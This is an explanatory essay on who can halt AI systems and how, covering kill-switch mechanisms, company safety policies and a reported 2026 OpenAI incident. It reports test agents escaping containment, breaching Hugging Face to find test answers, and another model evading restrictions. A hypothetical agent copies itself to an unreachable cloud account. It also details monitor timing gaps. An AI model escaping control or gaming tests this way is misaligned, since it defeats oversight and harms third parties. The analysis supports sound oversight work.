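# Who can halt an AI system, and how easy it should be

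## What does it mean to halt an AI system?

Halting an AI system means deliberately stopping its training, operation or release, either temporarily or permanently. Factories have had emergency buttons for generations, and engineers have long asked how to build an equivalent for software. The question became urgent for governments and AI companies too in 2026, after agents being tested at OpenAI broke out onto the open internet and a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Much of the debate since then has been about who may halt an AI system and how easy it should be.

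These systems run on large models. Developers train a model using software that processes vast amounts of data and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are close to what the developers want. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A large training run can occupy thousands of processors for weeks, so engineers save its state at intervals. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and training can resume from it. Running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference.

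An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps with little human input. The model itself only produces text. An ordinary program reads that text and carries out any requests in it, such as sending an email or deleting a file, using the passwords and digital keys it holds. The program then feeds the result back to the model for the next step. The legal scholar Perez (2026) concludes from this in *The Law of Stop* that someone can stop the agent from acting by revoking the program's keys or cutting its connection, even if the model keeps producing text.

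### What can be halted

The smallest thing anyone can halt is a single action, such as a payment that an agent has requested but the program has not yet sent. A broader halt stops a session, which is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. A developer can go further and stop every agent that runs on a given model, which interrupts the work of all the customers who rely on it. It can also close all public access to the model, including for chat users, though its own staff may still use it.

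Training runs and releases are a different sort of target. A company that halts a training run loses the computing time and any progress since the last checkpoint, but people outside the company need not notice. A company that halts a release may simply be deciding not to offer a finished model, without switching anything off. A larger halt on the scale therefore does not always include the smaller ones. Stopping a training run, for example, does not affect last year's model, which is still answering customers, so the company would have to halt the two separately.

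Halts also differ in how complete they are. Throttling slows a system down, for example by limiting its users or its computing power. Strictly speaking, this is not a halt, since the system keeps working, but it gives people time to find out what is going on. Suspending stops the system so that it can resume from the same point, which is what "pause" should mean. Shutting down ends the process, and the system must be started from scratch to be used again. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from July of that year, treats these as separate measures.

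Businesses that run agents already have versions of all this. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes a "session quarantine" that suspends one troubled task without crashing the agent, and a hard stop that cuts network connections and revokes the agent's keys. A circuit breaker trips automatically when, for example, spending passes a set limit. Some systems can also roll back changes to files or databases, but that is a repair rather than a halt. A halt only prevents further actions, so it can't recall a customer list that an agent has already emailed to a stranger.

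### Ability, authority, duty and willingness

"Can she stop the AI system?" can mean either "Does she have the technical ability to stop it?" or "Does she have stop authority, the recognised right to order a halt?" If she also has a duty to stop it, she is at fault if she does nothing. A person with the control, the right and the duty may still be unwilling to act.

Suppose an engineer is working the night shift at a deployer, an organisation that uses or offers an AI system built by another company. The firm's agents tidy customer records. She notices one of them requesting access to the payroll system, which has nothing to do with its task.

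A night-shift operator may have a working stop control, but company rules let only the incident manager use it, and he or she is asleep. The operator then has the ability to halt the agent but lacks the authority. Or the rules may let anyone on shift stop any agent, but this one has started a second copy under a cloud account to which she has no password, so she cannot reach the copy she is allowed to stop. She may also have both the control and the permission, but if no rule requires her to use them, she can leave a note for the morning team without failing at her job.

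Or suppose the handbook clearly requires her to stop any agent that strays from its task, and the control is in front of her. Last month a colleague followed that rule, but the agent turned out to be harmless, and he spent a week explaining the lost work to an angry client. She decides to watch for another hour. She is able to stop the agent but unwilling to, and improving the control would not change that.

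The worst position is probably to have the duty to stop an agent without the ability, as when a handbook makes someone with a read-only screen responsible for stopping it. Perez uses the term "liability sponge" for people in such posts, because they absorb the blame for a machine they do not control.

In real cases, people may be able to stop a system without having the authority to, or have both the ability and the authority and still not stop it. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. It did, and it also deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges to him. The stranger was able to halt the agent but had no authority to do so. At a Boston-area subway station in February 2026, a man lay caught at the foot of an escalator while riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Beside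 them was a marked stop button that anyone was entitled to press. Two people pulled at him briefly and moved on. Nobody pressed the button until a transit employee came, and the man died ten days later. Since some riders tried to help, they may not have thought of the button rather than been unwilling to press it.

Perez had two language models from rival companies classify 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. The models classified AI as central to the harm in 1,213 reports, and in 972 of those nothing stopped the system.

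| What the 972 incidents without a stop had in common | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone could have stopped the system and did not | 340 |
| The technical means existed, but nobody had the authority to use them or compel their use | 506 |
| The technology for a stop did not exist | 126 |

Authority appears to be the main gap, and Perez argues that it is for most kinds of harm, but there are reasons for caution. The database holds publicly reported incidents, so it is unlikely to include stops that prevented harm without attracting attention. The two models agreed in only about 60% of cases on whether a stop had been feasible, and Perez resolved the differences. A rule in the coding scheme counts deepfakes and similar material as gaps in authority, and a different rule would move many of them into the technical row. An unused stop also doesn't prove that anyone was unwilling to use it, because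 people sometimes fail to notice a problem.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems, which here include self-driving cars and robots. Perez found 35 incidents in which a stop on such a system was possible in principle but absent, and in 30 of them the missing piece was technical. The number of cases is small, and the classification used to sort them is the least reliable of the classifications, but the finding is a reason not to assume that better rules alone would let people stop agents.

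### Friction, false alarms and misses

Friction is everything that makes a halt slow, difficult or risky for the person ordering it. The night-shift engineer has to wake the manager to get his approval, and he will want proof that the agent is misbehaving and not just doing something clever. She also has to work out which of forty sessions to halt, and she risks her own standing if she turns out to be wrong.

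Halting an AI system is harder when one company notices the danger and another controls the system. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a campaign group's case for emergency shutdown powers, describes a hypothetical developer who notices a serious problem in a competitor's system. Reaching the right people and persuading them to act could take hours, days or longer. This is the group's estimate rather than a measurement, but the developer would have to find out whom to call, get an answer, and convince a stranger whose business would lose money.

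Friction helps prevent mistaken halts. A false alarm is a halt or warning when nothing dangerous was happening, and a miss is a failure to halt when something dangerous was. Removing friction usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, and adding it does the opposite. Better information can reduce both, since the engineer who can see why the agent is seeking payroll access doesn't have to guess as much.

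Even an escalator's stop button poses this problem. An abrupt stop can throw riders off their feet, and Washington's transit authority at first didn't publicise its buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. After a death on a Boston escalator in February, the transit authority there ran a campaign telling people to press the button. Perez reports that when the same escalator trapped someone else in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. The button had been there both times, but one rescue cannot show that the campaign worked, particularly after so much news coverage of the death.

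Some rules make halting the default when nobody is sure. OpenAI's responders must now pause an agent's suspicious activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). By contrast, the engineer who was unsure kept watching for another hour.

### Who controls the mechanism

So far, the engineer and the controls have belonged to the same firm, but often they do not. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes intervention levels, intervention owners and intervention actions. A level is a layer at which someone can interrupt the system, from chips and buildings up to software and communications. The owner is whoever has technical control at that level,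 and need not be the company that developed the AI or the one that owns the technology. The action is what the owner does there, and it can be narrow or broad. A network operator might block one internet address or many, and a data centre operator might disconnect one chip or the whole site.

Perez's survey of the places where a running agent can be halted shows how far control is spread.

| Where the halt takes effect | What it can leave behind | Who usually controls it |
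|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Instructions already issued | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | A program that retries or finds another route | Deployer |
| The server running the agent's program | The chance to restart the program elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
| The servers running the model | The program, with requests already sent | Model provider |
| The processors | Chips already in use, since export controls govern only their acquisition | Chip maker or regulator |
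| The power supply | Effects elsewhere, and perhaps damaged logs | Utility or data centre |

No one in the right-hand column can stop everything, and several of them might not know that anything is wrong. The same difficulty arises in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), which describes escalating responses from a developer's monitoring to disconnection from the electricity grid. Whoever decides on a halt therefore has to match the mechanism to the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that this person ask where the incident originates, which mechanism would end it with least disruption, who owns that mechanism and how to reach them, and how anyone will verify that it worked.

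An order for a partial halt can lead to a total one if the company has no way to carry out the order as written. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

### Is "switch" the wrong word?

Several specialists quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) object to talk of kill switches for this reason. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "reductive" to boil such a web of connected technologies down to one switch. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School preferred to speak of an ecosystem of actions that stop, isolate or safely degrade a system, and thought these actions useless to a company that had not settled its policies beforehand. Mark Nitzberg,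 director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, said that the idea is closer to an aspiration for AI than it is for a factory, which really does have one big switch.

The objection is right about systems spread across several firms but less convincing for a single agent on known machines. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably "technically trivial" (one unplugs a cable), but that a worldwide one would be almost impossible. Axios found a commercial product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and "switch" seems a fair enough name for that.

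The word "switch" does more harm when it makes the remaining questions look like engineering problems. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it still unclear who would trigger the switches that lawmakers want, what they would shut off and when using them would be justified. Perez answers by distinguishing the switch, a device, from stopping, an institutional practice with rules about who acts and on what evidence. More fundamentally, Vermeer thinks the incentives discourage companies from using a kill switch even where building one is easy, because a company that shuts a system down loses money and ground to its competitors.

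## Who can halt a training run or a release inside an AI company?

A halt costs a company money and sets it back against competitors, so several AI companies have tried to decide in advance when they would accept one. They did this in frontier safety policies, which are published rules for handling severe risks from their most capable models. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger safeguards or a halt. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for example, covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Staff test a new model against the thresholds and report the results to whoever decides whether the company goes ahead.

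The person who can halt a training run or a release is nearly always an executive. Lower-level employees can object, and some companies give them decent channels for doing so.

### Two signatures at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who runs the policy, decide whether to halt a training run or a release. Every three to six months, the company's specialists draft a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and the safeguards against them. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the officer then receive the report and the criticisms, judge whether the assessment is adequate, and decide what the company will develop and deploy.

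The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees that elects most of the board, are told of the decision afterwards. Both also receive the report and the internal criticism, so they would know if staff had objected. But the policy contains no procedure by which either could reverse the decision. A board can ordinarily overrule or dismiss a chief executive, and the trustees can change the board, but those are slow ways to stop a release that is only days away.

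The one exception concerns the argument that a risky model adds little danger because rivals' models are already dangerous. Anthropic calls this a marginal risk analysis, and if it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The extra approval is sensible because every company in a race can make this argument at once, and each can be right that its own model adds little while the total danger grows.

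Anthropic's policy is vaguer about disagreements between its two main decision-makers, the chief executive and the officer. One of the officer's duties is to approve relevant development and deployment decisions, which sounds like a veto. Elsewhere, the two make the "ultimate determination" together, with no rule for what happens if they disagree. So the officer may be able to stop a release alone, or may only advise the chief executive.

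Outsiders may also learn about a model's dangers only after it is in use, even if the company decided carefully. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it publishes an analysis of the model's dangers. But if only its own staff use the model, it has 30 days to publish after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to commission an outside review of a Risk Report whenever the Trust requests one, and the Trust approves the choice of reviewers. A review is also required when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can criticise the company in public, but they can't halt a training run or a release.

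### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, required Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

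In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier, so a lone pause could leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It divided the old policy into plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do, and recommendations for the whole industry that it won't commit to following alone.

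The revision removed a duty to stop, but in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought appropriate. Under its current policy, the company would also "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, though it is hard to see how anyone could tell if it failed to do so.

Two firm promises to delay remain, in an appendix about competitors. Both apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company sees AI progress at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because of automated research. Under the first promise, if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Under the second, if Anthropic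 has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

If Anthropic is level with one careless rival, neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and the rival has no strong safety argument. Most people picture this situation when they worry about a race. The restart rule (the conditions for resuming after a halt) is also odd when Anthropic does have a clear lead, because the delay can end once Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant, even if its model is no safer.

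The burden of proof has also moved. The 2023 rule required a pause if safeguards were missing, but the appendix requires one only if Anthropic has good evidence about its competitors' unreleased models, which it concedes it will often lack.

The change can be defended, because a narrower promise that a company keeps may be more useful than a strict one it would probably abandon under pressure. Anthropic also changed the policy through its own published procedure, which isn't the same as breaking it. But under that procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whom a pause rule would bind, can propose changes to the policy. The board approves the changes after consulting the Trust, and the company may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

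### The critics, and a pause in November

The case against one company pausing alone rests on the belief that a careful company does more good by leading the race than harm by speeding it up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his version of this argument the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, partly because recruits tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field, but he still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development altogether would be infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not develop the technology first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe development was possible.

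The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replied two days later in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that by racing for both capability and safety, Anthropic induces others to run both races, which does more harm than good if the safety standard at the "top" is still far too low. He also points out that Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place. If so, a company can set a good example without moving as fast. Amodei answers that the example has less influence from behind, which is plausible, but nobody has measured how much less.

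Other critics object to the broken expectation. In November, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement declaring that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The organisers cited the February decision on pausing, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic held back on its own, though accounts differ on what it delayed. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to a model's public release and describes limits on its use by employees. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company would delay full internal use of one model and pause the general release of new models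 until it improved its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. Amodei called the decision proactive, said that no incident had triggered it, and left room for a longer delay if safety work was unsatisfactory by January.

Anthropic chose to halt, though it no longer had a general duty to do so. This weakens the idea that competition makes any pause by a single company too damaging. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, Nolan reports. But that was one morning's trading in a company that had gone public the same month, and six weeks is a short pause. A pause long enough for a rival to train two more models would be a much harder test, and closer to what the February argument was about.

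### OpenAI's brakes

OpenAI's main rulebook is the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the tests and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Anthropic has not written down an equivalent power to overrule its chief executive.

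OpenAI's framework has two main thresholds. A model with "High" capability must have adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability must also have them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards are. If another company releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, provided that it announces the change publicly, keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

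Some of these arrangements are changing. In August 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. The company was rewriting its safety framework that month, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team behind the framework in July, but OpenAI replied that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute matters because executives depend on the people who test a model when deciding whether to stop it.

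In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be "safety cases", evidence-based arguments like those engineers prepare for aircraft and nuclear plants. The company called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

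*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 in the Chinese financial press, describes how the review works. The team running the training writes the safety case. Another team member then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

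This is an asymmetric stop right, a rule that makes stopping easier than continuing. One reviewer can stop the run, but all reviewers must accept it before it continues. There is no mention of a procedure for overruling a veto. For releases, the 2025 framework leaves the decision to the chief executive, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI also holds the senior leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case and for responding to incidents, and counts this in performance reviews. That should make the leader more careful, but it might also make them slower to report that their own run has gone wrong.

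Some halts don't need an executive. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within the set time, the training run pauses automatically. This is a default stop, in which an activity ends unless someone intervenes in time. It is a mild one because acknowledging the alert is enough to keep the run going, whereas a suspicious agent at OpenAI may continue only if responders identify a false alarm. If staff find a new problem that could undermine a safety case, such as a security hole, they must start a plan to pause every affected run.

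Carrying out an order to halt now takes less time than deciding to give one. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) that OpenAI has a mechanism that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Getting three senior people to read a safety case and a dissent report surely takes longer.

### The committee that can block a release

OpenAI's board committee also has powers that the company can't remove just by editing its own policy. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the non-profit that controls it, attached conditions. Under their agreements, the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the non-profit and can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

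That last provision is unusual. The committee may act on its judgment that a model which satisfies the framework is still too dangerous, without having to prove that anyone broke a rule or that a test came out badly. The conditions also bar directors of the business from weighing shareholders' financial interests when they decide safety and security questions, which on paper removes the main reason to avoid a halt.

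The committee has weaknesses as an emergency brake. In late 2025 it had four members, including its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University. It depends on what the company shows it, and part-time directors are unlikely to be watching when a training run goes wrong at night. The agreements also name releases specifically, so the committee's right to stop a training run is less explicit than its right to block a launch, though it oversees development too and could probably demand safeguards there.

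### Six companies compared

As written, company policies make a release easier to halt than a training run. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) and treated the conditions for halting deployment separately from those for halting development. It makes sense to separate them because keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it, but thieves could still steal its weights, and the model could still do damage inside the company. Only halting development or greatly improving security addresses those dangers.

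Some of the promises are much plainer than others. One of the plainest is in Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025), which says that if the company finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025), Meta promises not to release a model that would give significant help towards a catastrophe, and to stop developing one that would uniquely enable it. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) relies on internal councils to approve a safety case before deployment.

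xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) is the most numerical. For deployment, its models must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe under pressure. Anyone can check such a rule, but it is hard to see why a model that lies 49% of the time should be safe to release. xAI also promises a temporary full shutdown if letting a system run would materially and unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.

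| Company and policy date | Who can raise a concern | Who decides | Who can overrule | Proof | What permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Any employee; outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated; board and Trust must approve if marginal risk is central | A reasoned case that benefits justify the risks | Strong safety argument or loss of lead, in one scenario; otherwise not stated |
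| OpenAI, April 2025, with September 2026 guidelines | Any employee; Safety Advisory Group; author of dissent report | Chief executive or designate; each senior reviewer can veto a training run | Board; its safety committee can halt releases | Adequate safeguards for the threshold; a safety case for training | Safeguards that meet the standard; procedure after a veto not stated |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not stated for individual staff | Internal safety and compliance councils | Not stated | An adequate safety case for each threshold reached | Approval of the safety case; not stated for training |
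| Meta, February 2025 | Not stated for individual staff | Senior decision-makers | Not stated | Expert assessment of how far the model enables a catastrophe | Safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Any employee, anonymously if preferred | Executive officers or their delegates | Not stated | A case that the remaining risk is low or medium and benefits outweigh it | Better methods of mitigation |
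| xAI, August 2025 | Any employee, including to government agencies | Not stated; "risk owners" handle named dangers | Not stated | Benchmark limits for deployment; a material rise in catastrophic risk for shutdown | A more targeted response |

The dates matter, because companies rewrite these documents often. Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026.

The column on overruling is the emptiest, partly because boards have general powers that a safety policy doesn't need to repeat. But at most of these companies, a researcher who loses an argument with a vice-president can't tell from the published rules whether she can appeal to anyone else.

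The proof column is more encouraging. Most of the companies require someone to make a positive case before release, so a model that nobody has assessed shouldn't go out by default. But a training run that has already started usually continues unless someone intervenes. OpenAI's September guidelines are the clearest attempt to reverse that.

### Can ordinary staff stop anything?

None of the six policies gives staff below senior leadership a right to halt a training run or a release. At most, the policies give these staff a right to report concerns.

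Anthropic gives staff a fairly generous right to report suspected breaches of the policy. They can report anonymously and choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation, and brief the board on reports every quarter. If a report proves true and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly. At least 200 employees also see the full Risk Report, so many people could notice if the public version were misleading.

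But the policy doesn't require the disputed activity to stop during an investigation. Suppose a researcher files a report because she believes a training run has passed a threshold without the proper assessment. The run may still be going, or may have finished, by the time the investigator reaches a conclusion.

The channel also covers only suspected breaches of the policy, as AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, notes in its analysis. The February revision narrowed it further by leaving the company with fewer binding promises to break. Someone who thinks a release is reckless cannot use the channel if the chief executive and the officer have followed every step. That person can still criticise the draft Risk Report, and the criticism should reach the chief executive and then the board.

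For its dissent report, OpenAI assigns one employee to argue against the run, which is better than hoping somebody volunteers. Objecting carries much less social risk when it is an assigned job. The people who read the report hold the veto, so the dissenter can only try to persuade them.

An engineer with the right computer access could probably stop many training jobs, even without the authority to do so. It is unclear whether the protections for people who report a concern also cover people who act on one.

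Companies have reasons to leave these decisions to executives. A release decision draws on test results, security details and customer commitments that few employees see in full, and a large company has many people who might call for a halt by mistake. Executives also answer to boards and courts. But they have the most to lose commercially from a halt. One compromise would be to let more people order a short pause and have executives decide whether to extend it. A short pause in a training run would probably lose little work, because engineers can resume from the last checkpoint.

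### Pausing together

If competition discourages companies from pausing alone, they could agree to pause together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed this in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the others, who would pause related work. The developers would then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

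The scheme is attractive because the company that finds the danger no longer falls behind as a result. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to hold the companies to it: public pressure, a contract among the developers, a shared auditor, or a law. Public pressure could start at once but binds nobody, while a law binds every company but takes years. A contract falls between the two in speed and reach, but competition authorities tend to dislike agreements among rivals to hold back products, as Alaga and Schuett recognised.

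Under the scheme, a false alarm at one company would also halt work at all of them, and rivals might suspect the company that raised it of stalling for time. Because a failed test would still stop the company that ran it, developers would still have some incentive not to test thoroughly. A shared auditor would help with both problems if the companies gave it enough access.

The idea came back in 2026 as "pacing". The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want shared limits on how far new systems may exceed human abilities, with developers showing at each step that their safeguards work. They argue, much as Anthropic does, that a company that holds back alone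 can lose ground. OpenAI adds that it has accepted such a disadvantage itself by pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit lies or how a company would pass the check, the two points rivals would dispute.

Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei has proposed a compulsory wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself, Nolan reports. Two weeks is short, but a waiting period has an advantage over most of the rules above because it applies to every such model, without anyone having to notice a danger, persuade an executive or risk a career.

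## What happened when OpenAI paused its own training in 2026?

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI repeatedly halted parts of its research after agents it was testing broke into another company's systems. It described the halts in public posts, so this is probably the best-documented case of an AI developer stopping its own work for safety reasons. The posts give less detail about who made the decisions.

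### The test that nobody stopped

The incident began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. In July, agents escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never planned to release.

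Staff had earlier chances to step in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use a message board that agents had improvised. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. After the agents knocked out an internal service on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI stopped the test only after another alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in.

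The June responders had found the cause of the alarm, but that did not establish that the alarm was false. Suspicious activity is probably easier to dismiss once someone knows that it comes from a hacking test, since the models are supposed to hack during the test.

### Several halts

OpenAI's pause was a series of halts. On 19 and 20 July, responders stopped the active runs of the test and then blocked it from running again. The company also paused inference with its frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. By 23 July it had shut down the known work using the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the model itself. On 29 July, ten days after the first halt, staff with full authority to halt the model found another checkpoint from its family and shut that down too.

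The next halt involved Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI classes a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue.

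On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, calls the two-week pause the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety concerns. However, according to a passage quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, OpenAI had already suspended internal access to another model that tried to get round its restrictions, and restored access after strengthening the safeguards.

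Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training for two weeks. In its posts, OpenAI presents the pause mainly as time to secure its research environments. Emmanuel Marill, the company's head for Europe, told a German newspaper that OpenAI stopped training Astra for two weeks in August because the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) was not perfect, according to News.at's *Training von OpenAI-Modell aus Sicherheitsgründen gestoppt* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive, denied that any single event was decisive and cited accumulated research findings, according to 杨's *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

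These reasons are compatible, but the dates help show whether the written threshold caused the pause. If Marill is right about August, and the two weeks were over by the 18th, the pause began by about the 4th, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. The technology site TechSpot pointed out that OpenAI did not give a start date when it disclosed the slowdown, so this remains an inference.

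### Thirty minutes to clear an alarm

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is part of a new monitoring system that works in stages:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that the model produces.
2. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
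3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system picking up the activity.
4. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, at any hour.
5. If those teams cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

The new rule therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the activity to continue. On 27 June, the run continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the rule, they would have had to show that the agents had not broken out of bounds, which was impossible because the agents had done so. This assumes that the alarm would have received the highest priority, because the rule covers only alarms at that level.

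"Expected to" is also weaker than "must", and OpenAI has not explained what happens if one team has doubts and the other two are satisfied. The two half-hour limits together allow an hour, and agents can do a lot in that time. On 11 July, agents were sharing stolen Hugging Face credentials 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from the company's servers. Paged staff may end an experiment before the half hour is up, which helps if they recognise the danger quickly.

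OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because the company improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident. OpenAI now also requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, use tools in training or tests, and for all tool use by Astra. This wider coverage may matter more than the improved monitors. 杨 reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, admitted that OpenAI already had suitable monitoring tools in July but had not applied them to this test because it underestimated the model.

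Monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI uses this computing power even if no alarm ever goes off, whereas a pause delays training only when one does.

### How the work resumed

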